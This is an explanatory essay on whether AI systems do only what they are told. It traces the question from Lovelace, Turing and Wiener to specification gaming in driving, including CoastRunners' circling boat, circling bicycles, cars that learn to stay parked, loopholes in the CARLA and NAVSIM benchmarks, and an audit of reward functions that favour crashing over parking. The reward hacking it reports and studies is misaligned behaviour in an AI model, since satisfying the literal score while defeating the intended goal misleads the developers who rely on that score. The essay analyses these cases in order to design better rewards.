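# Do AI systems do only what they are told? Evidence from automated driving

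## What it means to say that a machine does only what it is told

People often say that a computer does only what it is told. When the computer is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the saying also implies a view about blame. If the system only follows its instructions, any harm it does must come from a bad order or a broken part. Automated driving is a good test of that view because fully and partly self-driving cars have been on public roads for years, and their accidents are documented in recall notices, investigators' reports and sometimes the developers' own accounts of what the software did.

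The idea that a machine does only what it is told is older than the electronic computer. In 1840 Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on his Analytical Engine, a design for a general calculating machine that would take its instructions from punched cards. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation with long notes, which she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage. In the last note she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it could not originate anything, but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

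The strongest version of the claim that grew out of her sentence is that only a computer's program and inputs determine how it passes from one state to the next. It has no wishes that could conflict with the program. Anyone with the program, the inputs and enough patience could therefore have worked out in advance everything it would do. On this view, a bad result means that the program or the inputs were bad, or that a component failed. A machine that learns is no exception, because somebody wrote the program by which it learns.

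### Turing's reply and Wiener's warning

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) addressed Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. He accepted much of the strong claim, including the part about learning. In his account, a learning machine's basic rules never change, and learning changes lesser rules with "only an ephemeral validity". He disputed how much follows from this.

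One version of the objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had not calculated what to expect, or had done so in a hurry. He thought people who find this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. A program can fully determine what a machine does while the machine remains opaque to everyone who deals with it. Lovelace had seen part of this herself, pointing out in another of her notes that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as the series of operations was known.

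Someone who programs an ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step, but the teacher of a learning machine, Turing wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He therefore found it strange to claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He added in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only". Later readers turned her description of what the engine could do into a limit.

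In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Wiener was the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and his evidence was a program that played checkers. Its programmer gave it a fixed list of factors to consider, such as the value of the pieces and their mobility. The program then reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weight of each factor to fit the games that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

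But people remember the article for its warning about obedience. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that goes on making unsaleable bottles until the owner is bankrupt, and a machine trained on war games that wins "on points" but the nation does not survive. He compared them to the old stories in which magic grants a wish literally. If a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He illustrated the speed problem with driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can sense the danger and stop.

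The strong claim therefore faces two problems. Turing argues that people may not know what they have ordered, and Wiener argues that even people who know exactly what they ordered, and get it, may be ruined by it.

### How exact execution can still go wrong

Turing also distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion, a distinction that bears directly on the idea that harm requires a bad order or a broken part. Errors of functioning are mechanical or electrical faults that make a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Errors of conclusion can arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output, and a machine with no faults can make them. Turing's example was a machine that draws general conclusions from particular observations, a method that is bound to give false results now and then.

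A car's computer may likewise carry out every multiplication correctly and arrive at numbers that mean "the lane ahead is clear" when a person is standing in it. No part has broken, and nobody ordered the mistake in any sense that a court or a passenger would recognise. The processor has done what its code required, which was to compute an estimate, but the estimate was wrong.

Code contains a programmer's instructions but not the reasons for them. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three specifications that the word "told" conflates. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants. The design specification is what the designer builds into the system, which is nearly always a simplified version of the ideal. The revealed specification is what the system does in use. Wiener's bottle factory fails because its design specification differs from the ideal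 one, while Turing's errors of conclusion are differences between the design specification and the system's behaviour. In both cases, the computer executes its code correctly.

### Four ways of telling

How easily these gaps open depends on the form in which people convey what they want. Developers of automated cars use four.

Programmers can write a rule, such as "if the light is red, stop before the line." This form of instruction is the closest to Lovelace's sentence and the easiest to audit, since anybody who can read the code can see what it requires. But a rule can fail in situations its writer did not foresee. Turing used traffic lights to make this point. A rule to stop at red and go at green is no help if a fault makes both appear together. He wrote that perhaps it is safest to stop, but that this decision may cause some further difficulty later, and he thought it impossible to write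 rules for every eventuality. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh said she had often been stuck in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid a moving object, as its programmers had told it to, when the object was something like a plastic bag in the wind.

Developers can also write a formula that scores results and let the system find out how to score well. A learning algorithm tries different actions, and those that earn points become more likely. Turing had already experimented with teaching a machine by reward and punishment, though he did not consider the attempt a success. He noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. The pupil must work out the rest of the task itself. The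 Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell sees the difficulty of specifying objectives completely and correctly as a reason to abandon fixed objectives and build machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

A third way to tell a machine what to do is to give it examples to copy. In imitation learning, engineers record human drivers and train a system to do what the drivers did in the same circumstances. Nobody states a goal. Rudner and Toner think this works fairly well for driving, because driving is easy to demonstrate, though the method cannot go beyond what people are able to demonstrate. The instruction, if it can still be called that, is the whole body of recordings, including every habit of the recorded drivers, whether or not the engineers noticed it or would have approved of it.

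Lastly, someone can give an order in words. Most people picture this when they think of telling a machine to do something, but this form of telling depends most on the others. Turing explained why with an example in which a teacher says, "Do your homework now". To start work, the machine must register that the teacher said this, accept that what the teacher says is true, conclude that the homework is to be done, and be built to turn such a conclusion into action. Something that people have already programmed or trained must therefore turn the words into behaviour, and it can go wrong in all the ways described above.

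### The ride to the airport

In the standard example of a verbal instruction going wrong, a passenger asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The car follows the request literally and causes mayhem.

The earliest version of the story that can be dated is in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), an essay that a computing research blog introduced on 26 January 2015. Tom Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Horvitz was a former president. They asked whether such a car would drive at 300 mph while running over pedestrians. A LessWrong user quoted the passage in a post now titled *(misleading title removed)*. When Dietterich and Horvitz printed the passage again that October, in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, they changed the speed to 125 mph and described the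 car only as putting pedestrians and other drivers at risk. The best-known wording is probably in the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, where the passenger arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". That page is undated, but it mentions a conference held in 2015, so its present form dates from that year or later. It is doubtful that Dietterich and Horvitz invented the story, since they wrote that similar scenarios had recently appeared in the press.

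They told the story to play down the problem, or at least to make it seem manageable. They argued that people had failed to instruct the system correctly, that this was not a new problem, and that the remedy was a system that reasons about what people intend and asks when it is unsure. The LessWrong author objected that a machine with that much common sense was far beyond the state of the art. That objection was fair in 2015. It is much weaker now that language models can easily interpret a hurried passenger's request, though interpreting the request correctly does not guarantee good driving.

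Unlike the passenger in the story, the passenger of a real driverless taxi chooses only the destination. The car's developers have already determined how fast and how boldly it drives, using rules, scores and examples. The story would be more instructive if the developers asked for speed instead, in the form of a score.

That requires three terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from points. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. It may be a list that somebody wrote, but usually it is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numbers a training process has adjusted. A reward function is the formula that gives the system points for each step of its behaviour. The return is the total over one trip: if the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂ and so on up to the last step T, the return is

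G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Researchers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor below 1. Training searches for a policy with a high average return.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the airport is 20 kilometres away and the developers deduct one point for every second of the trip. At a steady 50 km/h, the trip lasts 1,440 seconds and the return is −1,440. At 200 km/h, roughly the 125 mph of the October version, it lasts 360 seconds and the return is −360. To discourage collisions, the developers also deduct 5,000 points for each one. If one fast trip in ten ends with a collision on arrival, and no slow trip does, the average return for driving fast is −360 − 500 = −860, still far better than −1,440. The slow trip has the higher return only if the deduction exceeds 10,800 points. The deduction lowers the return for a collision without forbidding it, and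 5,000 points is too little to make driving slowly the better option.

A policy that drives at 200 km/h under this formula is an example of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call it reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, had collected around 60 real examples, including a boat in a racing game that circled for points and never finished the course.

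The definition of "gaming" does not require a system to know the rules and deliberately bend them, though the word suggests it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to how people specified the task, not to the learning algorithm, which has done its job when it finds a high return. They also acknowledge that there is no objective way to tell an undesirable trick from a welcome new idea. The difference depends on what the designer wanted, which the learner has access to only through the score. A strong algorithm may find a loophole in a slightly wrong scoring formula that a weak one might never find, so an error in the formula can be harmless for years and start to matter when the learning improves.

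The saying that a machine does only what it is told is fairly accurate for specification gaming, since the system in the example did follow its instructions. But this is not reassuring, because none of the developers' instructions looked bad on its face, and they had even accounted for collisions.

The saying fits less well once training is over. On the road, the car usually uses the policy without the reward function. That policy earned a high return in the situations that came up in training. In a situation that never came up, training did not reward any particular behaviour, so it is hard to say what the system "was told" to do.

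### Inside an automated car

An automated car uses several of these forms of instruction in different parts of its software. Those parts are usually perception, prediction and planning.

Perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, including lanes, cyclists and how fast they are moving. Engineers train it on large numbers of recorded scenes in which people have marked the objects. Prediction, which is also largely learned, estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, typically as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning picks the car's own path and speed. In many designs, the planner generates candidate paths and compares them using a formula that weighs progress, comfort, distance from other road users and traffic law. Programmers traditionally wrote that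 formula and the surrounding rules by hand, but more of the planning is now learned. Control software then converts the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration. Some developers now train a single network to go from camera images to a path, with no separate stages that an engineer could inspect, although they may still place hand-written checks around it.

According to Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*, an automated vehicle chooses each action from its present state, its previous state and the state it expects next, with incomplete knowledge of its surroundings and only probabilities to go on. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. A hand-written rule in the planner is therefore only as good as the learned estimate it receives. A programmer can write "never drive into a pedestrian" and the planner can apply the rule without exception, but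 it applies the rule to whatever the perception system has labelled a pedestrian.

How much of the driving the machine does also varies, and the law and the public often confuse the two main kinds of system. A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a human in the driver's seat must watch the road and remains responsible. An automated driving system does all of the driving, as in a driverless taxi, where there may be nobody in the front seats. The distinction matters for blame because driver assistance relies on a person as well as a machine to follow instructions, and people do so less reliably. Dietterich and Horvitz pointed to airline accidents that happened after pilots took over from an autopilot. A driver who has not been paying very close attention does not know the situation well enough to decide what to do, and may have only a second or two to decide.

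### What to ask of each case

Rudner and Toner recommend that policymakers considering a machine learning system ask what objective people have specified for it and what perverse behaviour might result from optimising that objective. Those are questions to ask in advance, but after a crash, or after a simulated car has learned something absurd, four others help distinguish the possibilities that the old saying combines.

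An unsafe incident involving an automated driving system raises four questions. The first is what people had told the system to do, which has to be established from the code, the formula, the training data or the recorded order rather than from assumptions about what a car is for. The second is whether they had told it through a programmed rule, a score, examples to copy, or words. The third is whether the system complied, and the answer can depend on whose instruction is meant. For example, Waymo's driverless taxis broke traffic law when they passed stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026, but they may still have executed their code perfectly. The fourth is why the result was unsafe. A part may have failed, the software may have misjudged the scene, the instruction may have left something out, or two instructions may have conflicted.

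## Game and simulator drivers that collect points without finishing

The circling boat in Krakovna and colleagues' list comes from the computer game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the case first-hand. Most players try to finish the boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

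The researchers put the game into an internal benchmark for racing. They assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, which was natural because a boat that follows the route passes the targets. But three targets in an isolated lagoon reappeared some time after a boat had knocked them over. The trained boat turned in a large circle there, timed to hit all three just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average it still scored 20% more than human players, and more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

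The developers told the boat what to do through a score, and it did what the score rewarded, which did not include racing. OpenAI suggested having the system learn from recordings of human players, since nearly all of them would try to finish. It also suggested letting a system infer the usual aim of racing games from many similar games, though the system might also infer that leaving the road matters little. Developers can also reward racing directly. According to *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), GT Sophy, an agent that plays the racing game Gran Turismo, earns reward for progress along the centre line of the track and loses points for hitting walls or leaving the course.

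### The bicycle that rode in circles

An older case shows how an extra reward can spoil a sound objective. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. A beginner learns very little from a reward for arrival alone, because it falls over long before it arrives. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding towards the goal. This is reward shaping, which means giving extra reward for behaviour the designers think will help, to make learning faster.

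They deducted nothing for riding away from the goal, and the bicycle learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They wrote that such behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

In a made-up example, a car starts 1,000 metres from its goal. It earns one point for every metre it gets closer, loses nothing for getting farther away, and earns 500 points for arriving. A direct trip therefore earns 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 points.

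If the car instead drives in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer to the goal during one half of each lap and 60 metres farther away during the other. It earns 60 points for the first half and loses none for the second, so every lap adds 60 points. After 25 laps it has earned as much as the direct trip, and after 26 laps it has 1,560 points without having reached the goal. At 10 metres per second, 26 laps take about eight minutes.

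The car can collect extra points and still reach the goal. One lap followed by the direct trip also earns 1,560 points. If there is a time limit, the best policy is to circle for as long as possible and then drive to the goal. Without a time limit or a discount on later rewards, driving another lap first always earns more.

A time penalty can stop the car from circling, but only if it is large enough. A lap is about 188 metres long and takes about 19 seconds, so with a penalty of one point per second it still earns a net 41 points. In general, a lap of radius r at speed v earns 2r points before the penalty and takes 2πr/v seconds, so circling gains points as long as the penalty per second is below v/π, which is about 3.2 points here. This threshold depends on the car's speed but not on the radius, so a penalty that stops a slow car from circling may be too small for a fast one.

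Researchers still write rewards like this. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm that moves among pillars earns points for getting closer to its goal and loses none for moving away, though a constant penalty per step discourages long detours. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the driving reward functions they checked.

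### A form of extra reward that cannot pay for circles

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward and gave a form that avoids them. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every situation s. When the system moves from situation s to situation s', it receives

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

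where γ is the discount factor. They proved that every policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and the other way round.

The potential works like height on a map. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as much as they have descended, whatever the route. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a trip of T steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

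because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. With γ below 1, the same cancellation happens once each reward has its discount, which is why γ appears in the formula.

For the car, the potential can be minus the distance to the goal in metres, which makes it −1,000 at the start and 0 at the goal. The car still earns a point for every metre it gets closer, but now it also loses one for every metre it gets farther away. The lap earns 60 points on one half and loses 60 on the other.

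| Trip | Points for approach only | Potential-based points |
|---|---|---|
| One lap | 60 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| Direct trip, with the bonus | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| One lap, then the direct trip | 1,560 | 1,500 |

The last two rows are now equal because this reward does not depend on how long the trip takes. A penalty of one point per second would put the direct trip 19 points ahead, with no gain from circling to offset the penalty.

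If a trip times out when the car is 10 metres short of the goal, the car keeps 990 shaping points. The proof for the undiscounted case excludes this by assuming that every trip ends in the same final state, where the potential is zero. A developer who cuts trips off early has to add a final shaping reward equal to the change from the car's last potential to zero.

Klassen also explains that the ideal potential is the best return still obtainable from each situation, but that a rough estimate can serve instead. In one experiment, an agent crossing a grid lost one point per step, and its attempts to move in a chosen direction succeeded about 80% of the time. The researchers set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, which is roughly the score the agent could expect for the rest of the trip.

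This repair keeps the hints from distorting the original objective, which was sound in the bicycle's case, but it cannot supply a missing objective. Krakovna and colleagues present CoastRunners as a case of bad shaping, in which the targets gave extra reward on the way to the finish. By OpenAI's own account, however, the points for the targets were the game's score, and progress earned no separate reward. Adding a potential to that score would have left circling a better policy than finishing.

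### Cars that learn to stand still

A developer who worries about crashes may make the opposite mistake, penalizing collisions and rewarding nothing. In the simplest example, the reward is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A parked car has a return of 0, the highest possible. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an average return of −0.1. A perfect driver would also get 0, but a learner has to crash many times to become one, while it can get the maximum at once by standing still.

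Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, trained cars with this reward in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, as baselines for their own method. With the two learning algorithms they tried, the cars averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered about 5 and 15 metres per trip, and completed 1% of their routes. The simulator ended a trip if the car stayed below 1 km/h for 90 seconds, but the reward formula did not penalise this.

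These baselines used the same settings as DriveMind, so better tuning might have helped some of them. It would hardly have helped the collision-only cars, whose policy was already close to the best one for their reward.

Two other baselines in the same comparison show the effect of adding a reward for speed. LORD compares the scene with a description of something bad, such as a collision in progress, and deducts points for resemblance. Its cars averaged 0.17 km/h, and route completion was 2%. LORD-Speed adds a reward for speed, and its cars averaged 18.9 km/h, with route completion of 87%. But their average speed at collision also rose, from 0.02 to 2.8 km/h, and they finished only 67% of trips without a collision. DriveMind, which combines a reward for suitable speed with several other terms, finished 97% of trips without a collision.

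However, a car may also barely move because it failed to learn what it was rewarded for. That is the more likely explanation for ASAP-RL, a baseline that earned points for distance along the route and for overtaking but averaged only 1.25 km/h. Wasif and colleagues describe it as aggressive, which is hard to reconcile with that speed. To an observer, it would look much like the collision-only cars.

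Researchers now often add a reward term to discourage standing still. For a car-like robot that has to escape from a dead end, *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a small reward for speed and turning, alongside 500 points for reaching the goal and −500 for a crash. The small reward would also reward driving in circles, so the 500 points must outweigh whatever the robot could collect that way. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a study of automated parking, penalizes elapsed time to discourage both idling and spinning. It also penalizes switching between forward and reverse, because learners often switch rapidly between the two to exploit rewards for single steps. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes in its list of rewards in use a small bonus for every step without a collision, which on its own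 would keep rewarding a parked car until the trip ended.

The weights in a driver's reward can matter as much as which terms it includes. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, deliberately gave their simulated drivers random weights for the same penalties. Reaching a waypoint always earned 0.25 points. A collision deducted C(1 + 0.1v) points, where v is the speed in metres per second and C ranged from 0 to 1. A driver with C = 0.05 loses 0.1 points for a crash at 10 metres per second, less than half of what it earns at the next waypoint, and the crash does not end the trip. Some of the drivers put avoiding collisions above everything else, while others largely ignored them.

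### Loopholes in current driving benchmarks

Few planners from 2025 and 2026 learn from scratch and end up circling for points. Many first imitate recorded human drivers, and developers then fine-tune them on a score, increasingly that of a public benchmark. When they use a benchmark's score this way, any loophole in it becomes part of what the planner is told to do.

CARLA's public leaderboard had one that resembles the parked car. In version 2.0, the score for a route was the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives 0.60 as the factor for hitting another vehicle. Version 2.1 instead divides the percentage by 1 plus a sum of coefficients, and *Safety2Drive* (2025) gives 0.70 as the coefficient for the same collision. Suppose a planner hits one vehicle in every quarter of the route:

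| Route completed | Collisions | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| 75% | 3 | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| 100% | 4 | 13.0 | 26.3 |

Under the old formula, this planner scores highest if it stops halfway. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that agents benefited from stopping early, and that the new formula strongly favours finishing. Some benchmarks still multiply the penalties. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that the problem is worst on long routes, and uses a normalised score for those routes.

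Even a score that rewards finishing may not show whether a planner stops when it should. In one CARLA test in *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), the car encountered gaps it could not pass. One agent that never stopped at them scored higher than the agents that always stopped, but another that never stopped scored lower.

Some developers now look for loopholes before they train. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Lu, Huang and colleagues used a Waymo benchmark that compares a planned path with up to three paths scored by human raters. They saw two ways to cheat. The benchmark checks the planned path only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path can wander in between. It also counts only the best match among the rated paths, so a planner can specialise in whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. For training, they checked the path every second from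 1 to 5 and replaced the best match with a weighted average, using weights the planner could not influence.

Lu and colleagues kept the standard score for evaluation, on 100 driving sequences held out from training. With the original reward, the planner peaked at 7.99. The extra checkpoints alone gave 7.97, the weighted average alone 8.15, and both together 8.21 in the best setting. The checkpoints alone were unlikely to raise the standard score, because it doesn't cover the times they added. The results therefore don't show how far a planner would have wandered between the two original checkpoints. In another run, the score on the training sequences kept rising while the held-out score fell. Lu and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking, though with only 338 training sequences, ordinary overfitting would look the same.

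There is more direct evidence from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second driving plans. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined planners before and after developers had optimised them for scores of this kind. In its original form, the NAVSIM score is

collision score × road score × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and causing a collision with another road user or leaving the road brings the whole score to zero. Driving on the wrong side of the road has no weight. To test this, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans that matched in other respects. The wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, and the mean difference in score was about 0.00002.

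Optimising a planner can raise its benchmark score while making its plans somewhat worse in other ways. For the smaller version of a planner called ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.863 to 0.905, but compliance with lane direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967 and lane keeping from 0.860 to 0.802. Its planned paths also became much more jagged, which barely affects the score because a simulated controller smooths the path before scoring. In one scene, a visibly wobbling plan from another planner scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878. This trade-off is not inevitable, since the planner NoRD improved its score, lane direction and smoothness together, perhaps because it started from a much lower score and had more ordinary mistakes to correct.

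The controller affected whether reinforcement learning helped. Zhu and colleagues also ran planners in a simulator where the planners replanned every half second. With the controller in place, reinforcement learning reduced the number of times the planner Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27, over 288 scenes. When the simulator instead moved the car exactly as planned, the same training raised the number from 26 to 111. Training also improved both sizes of ReCogDrive with the controller and made them worse without it, while NoRD improved either way.

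Zhu and colleagues have not isolated the cause of the reversal. They suggest that the controller may suppress variations in the plans that would do harm if the car followed them exactly. In an earlier run without the controller, 83% of the plans from the optimised Qwen-Drive had the car slowing down. Yet in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment, which kept delaying the slowdown.

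## Published reward functions that prefer a crash to staying parked

A driving reward with no loophole can still penalize a crash far too lightly. Knox and colleagues, from Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, looked for this and other mistakes in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Their audit appeared as a preprint in April 2021 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

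The 19 papers included everything on the subject that the team found in leading robotics and machine learning venues. The team arbitrarily chose 10 of them for a closer look. Only one of the 10 thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that ended a trip. For the other nine, the team had to write to the authors.

Five of the audit's eight checks test for definite faults: hints about how to drive mixed in with the real objective, trips ranked in the wrong order, too much tolerance for risk, loopholes, and outcomes that the formula leaves out. The other three test for warning signs, such as a formula that counts the same outcome twice.

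### A crash against a parked car

The simplest check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. The team could estimate both returns for nine of the 10 papers, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

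Each paper uses its own scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable:

| Task | Crash halfway | Never leaving | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving (2020, manoeuvres only) | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
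| Town driving (2020, full control) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway driving with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The audit prints a crash return of −515.71 for the crowd, which is a mistake. The terms of the formula add up to about −2,342, which is also the value needed to get the audit's later results for this paper.

Where a paper did not give the length of a trip, the team usually assumed 1 km. Other assumptions would change the totals, but the ranking of crashing above staying parked is often hard to reverse. The 2017 town-driving reward, released with the CARLA simulator, gave one point per metre. As the team read it, the reward subtracted 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely, plus 2 points for leaving the lane, so a crash after only three metres scored higher than staying parked.

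All nine functions gave the highest return to arriving safely, so a car that could finish the trip would gain nothing by crashing instead. Ranking a crash above staying parked starts to matter when finishing is difficult or impossible. The roundabout reward deducted 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, which ended the trip. A car stuck behind an obstacle would lose 50 points by waiting for the 50-second time limit, but only 10 or 11 by driving into the obstacle straight away. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a car might crash because penalties for waiting can add up to more than the penalty for a collision.

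### How many crashes a reward function accepts

A reward function can rank a crash below parking and still accept a great many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues treat driving as a gamble. Suppose a policy arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same average return when

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where each G is the return for that kind of trip. Solving for p gives

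p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

This value of p is the indifference point. A policy scores better than a parked car if it arrives more often than this, and worse if it arrives less often. People make a similar judgement when they decide not to drive in a snowstorm.

On an invented 10 km trip, a car earns one point per kilometre and loses 20 points for a crash. Arriving earns 10 points, a crash halfway earns 5 − 20 = −15, and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving is 15/25 = 0.6. In ten trips at that rate, the car arrives six times and crashes four times. It drives 60 km on the successful trips and 20 km on the others, for a total of 80 km and one crash per 20 km.

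If the penalty is only 3 points, a crash halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, which is more than a parked car gets. The formula then gives p = −0.25, which cannot be a probability. There is no indifference point because even a car that crashed halfway on every trip would score better than one that never left.

When the car gets one point per kilometre and nothing for parking, driving breaks even with parking if the penalty for a crash equals the points the car gets between crashes. A 20-point penalty therefore breaks even at one crash per 20 km. To break even at one crash per million kilometres, the penalty must be a million points, which is 100,000 times the reward for a perfect trip and puts the indifference point at about 0.99999.

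A penalty for standing still weakens the effect of the crash penalty. If the designer in the example keeps the 20-point crash penalty but also deducts 10 points from a car that stays parked, the indifference point falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the break-even rate rises to one crash per 7.5 km.

Only two of the nine published functions have an indifference point. The function for turning at an intersection has one of 0.835, which means one crash per 110 metres because the trip is only about 20 metres long. The function for driving through a crowd has one of 0.962, or one crash per 1.02 km.

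Knox and colleagues compared these figures with estimated crash rates for US drivers. The worst driver in their comparison was a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whose crash risk they took to be 37 times that of other drivers of that age. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, the one for crowds, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score as well as a parked car.

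The comparison is rough because the human figures count police-reported crashes, while a simulator can count every bump, and because driving a few metres through a crowd is not typical. These differences would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 2,000. A fairer objection is that the papers describe research systems, not cars for sale, and that one of them was about a racing video game, which its team says should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

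The break-even rate also doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. If the car can avoid a crash without losing much progress, even a small penalty gives it a reason to do so. Sisask et al. modelled their rewards on those of Gigaflow, an earlier system in which many simulated cars learn by driving among each other. In their version, the penalty for a crash at 10 metres per second is at most 2 points, as much as a car earns at eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. Yet Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. That result is easier to achieve among other Gigaflow cars than in real traffic, but it shows that a lenient reward function can produce a careful driver.

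### The beginner that never moves

The main objection to a heavy crash penalty is that it would stop a beginner from learning. Suppose the penalty is a million points and a beginner crashes halfway on one trip in ten. Its average return is about −99,990 points. Even after much practice, when it crashes on only one trip in a thousand, its average is still about −990. Parking always earns 0, so keeping the car parked is the correct choice for now, but it also prevents the car from getting any more practice.

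Wasif and colleagues describe one of their baselines, which had a hand-designed reward with a heavy collision penalty, as comfortable but often overly conservative.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give their planner up to 100 points for completing its route. A collision ends the trip and deducts one point. They kept this penalty small so that a planner early in training would not do worse by driving than by staying parked. The car also loses the points it could have earned on the rest of the route, which is usually a much bigger loss. This reward fails the audit's test because a crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns nothing. But it trained a good planner by the standards of the field. On a difficult CARLA benchmark, the planner scored 64 out of 100, which was 42 and 57 points more than two earlier planners that also used reinforcement learning.

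Knox and colleagues reply that developers can get past the beginner's problem by starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or by starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Knox and colleagues also find the objection flawed, because the penalty a learner can bear depends on how well it currently drives, while the real objective should not depend on the skill of whoever is trying to meet it. A penalty that suits a beginner will be too small later.

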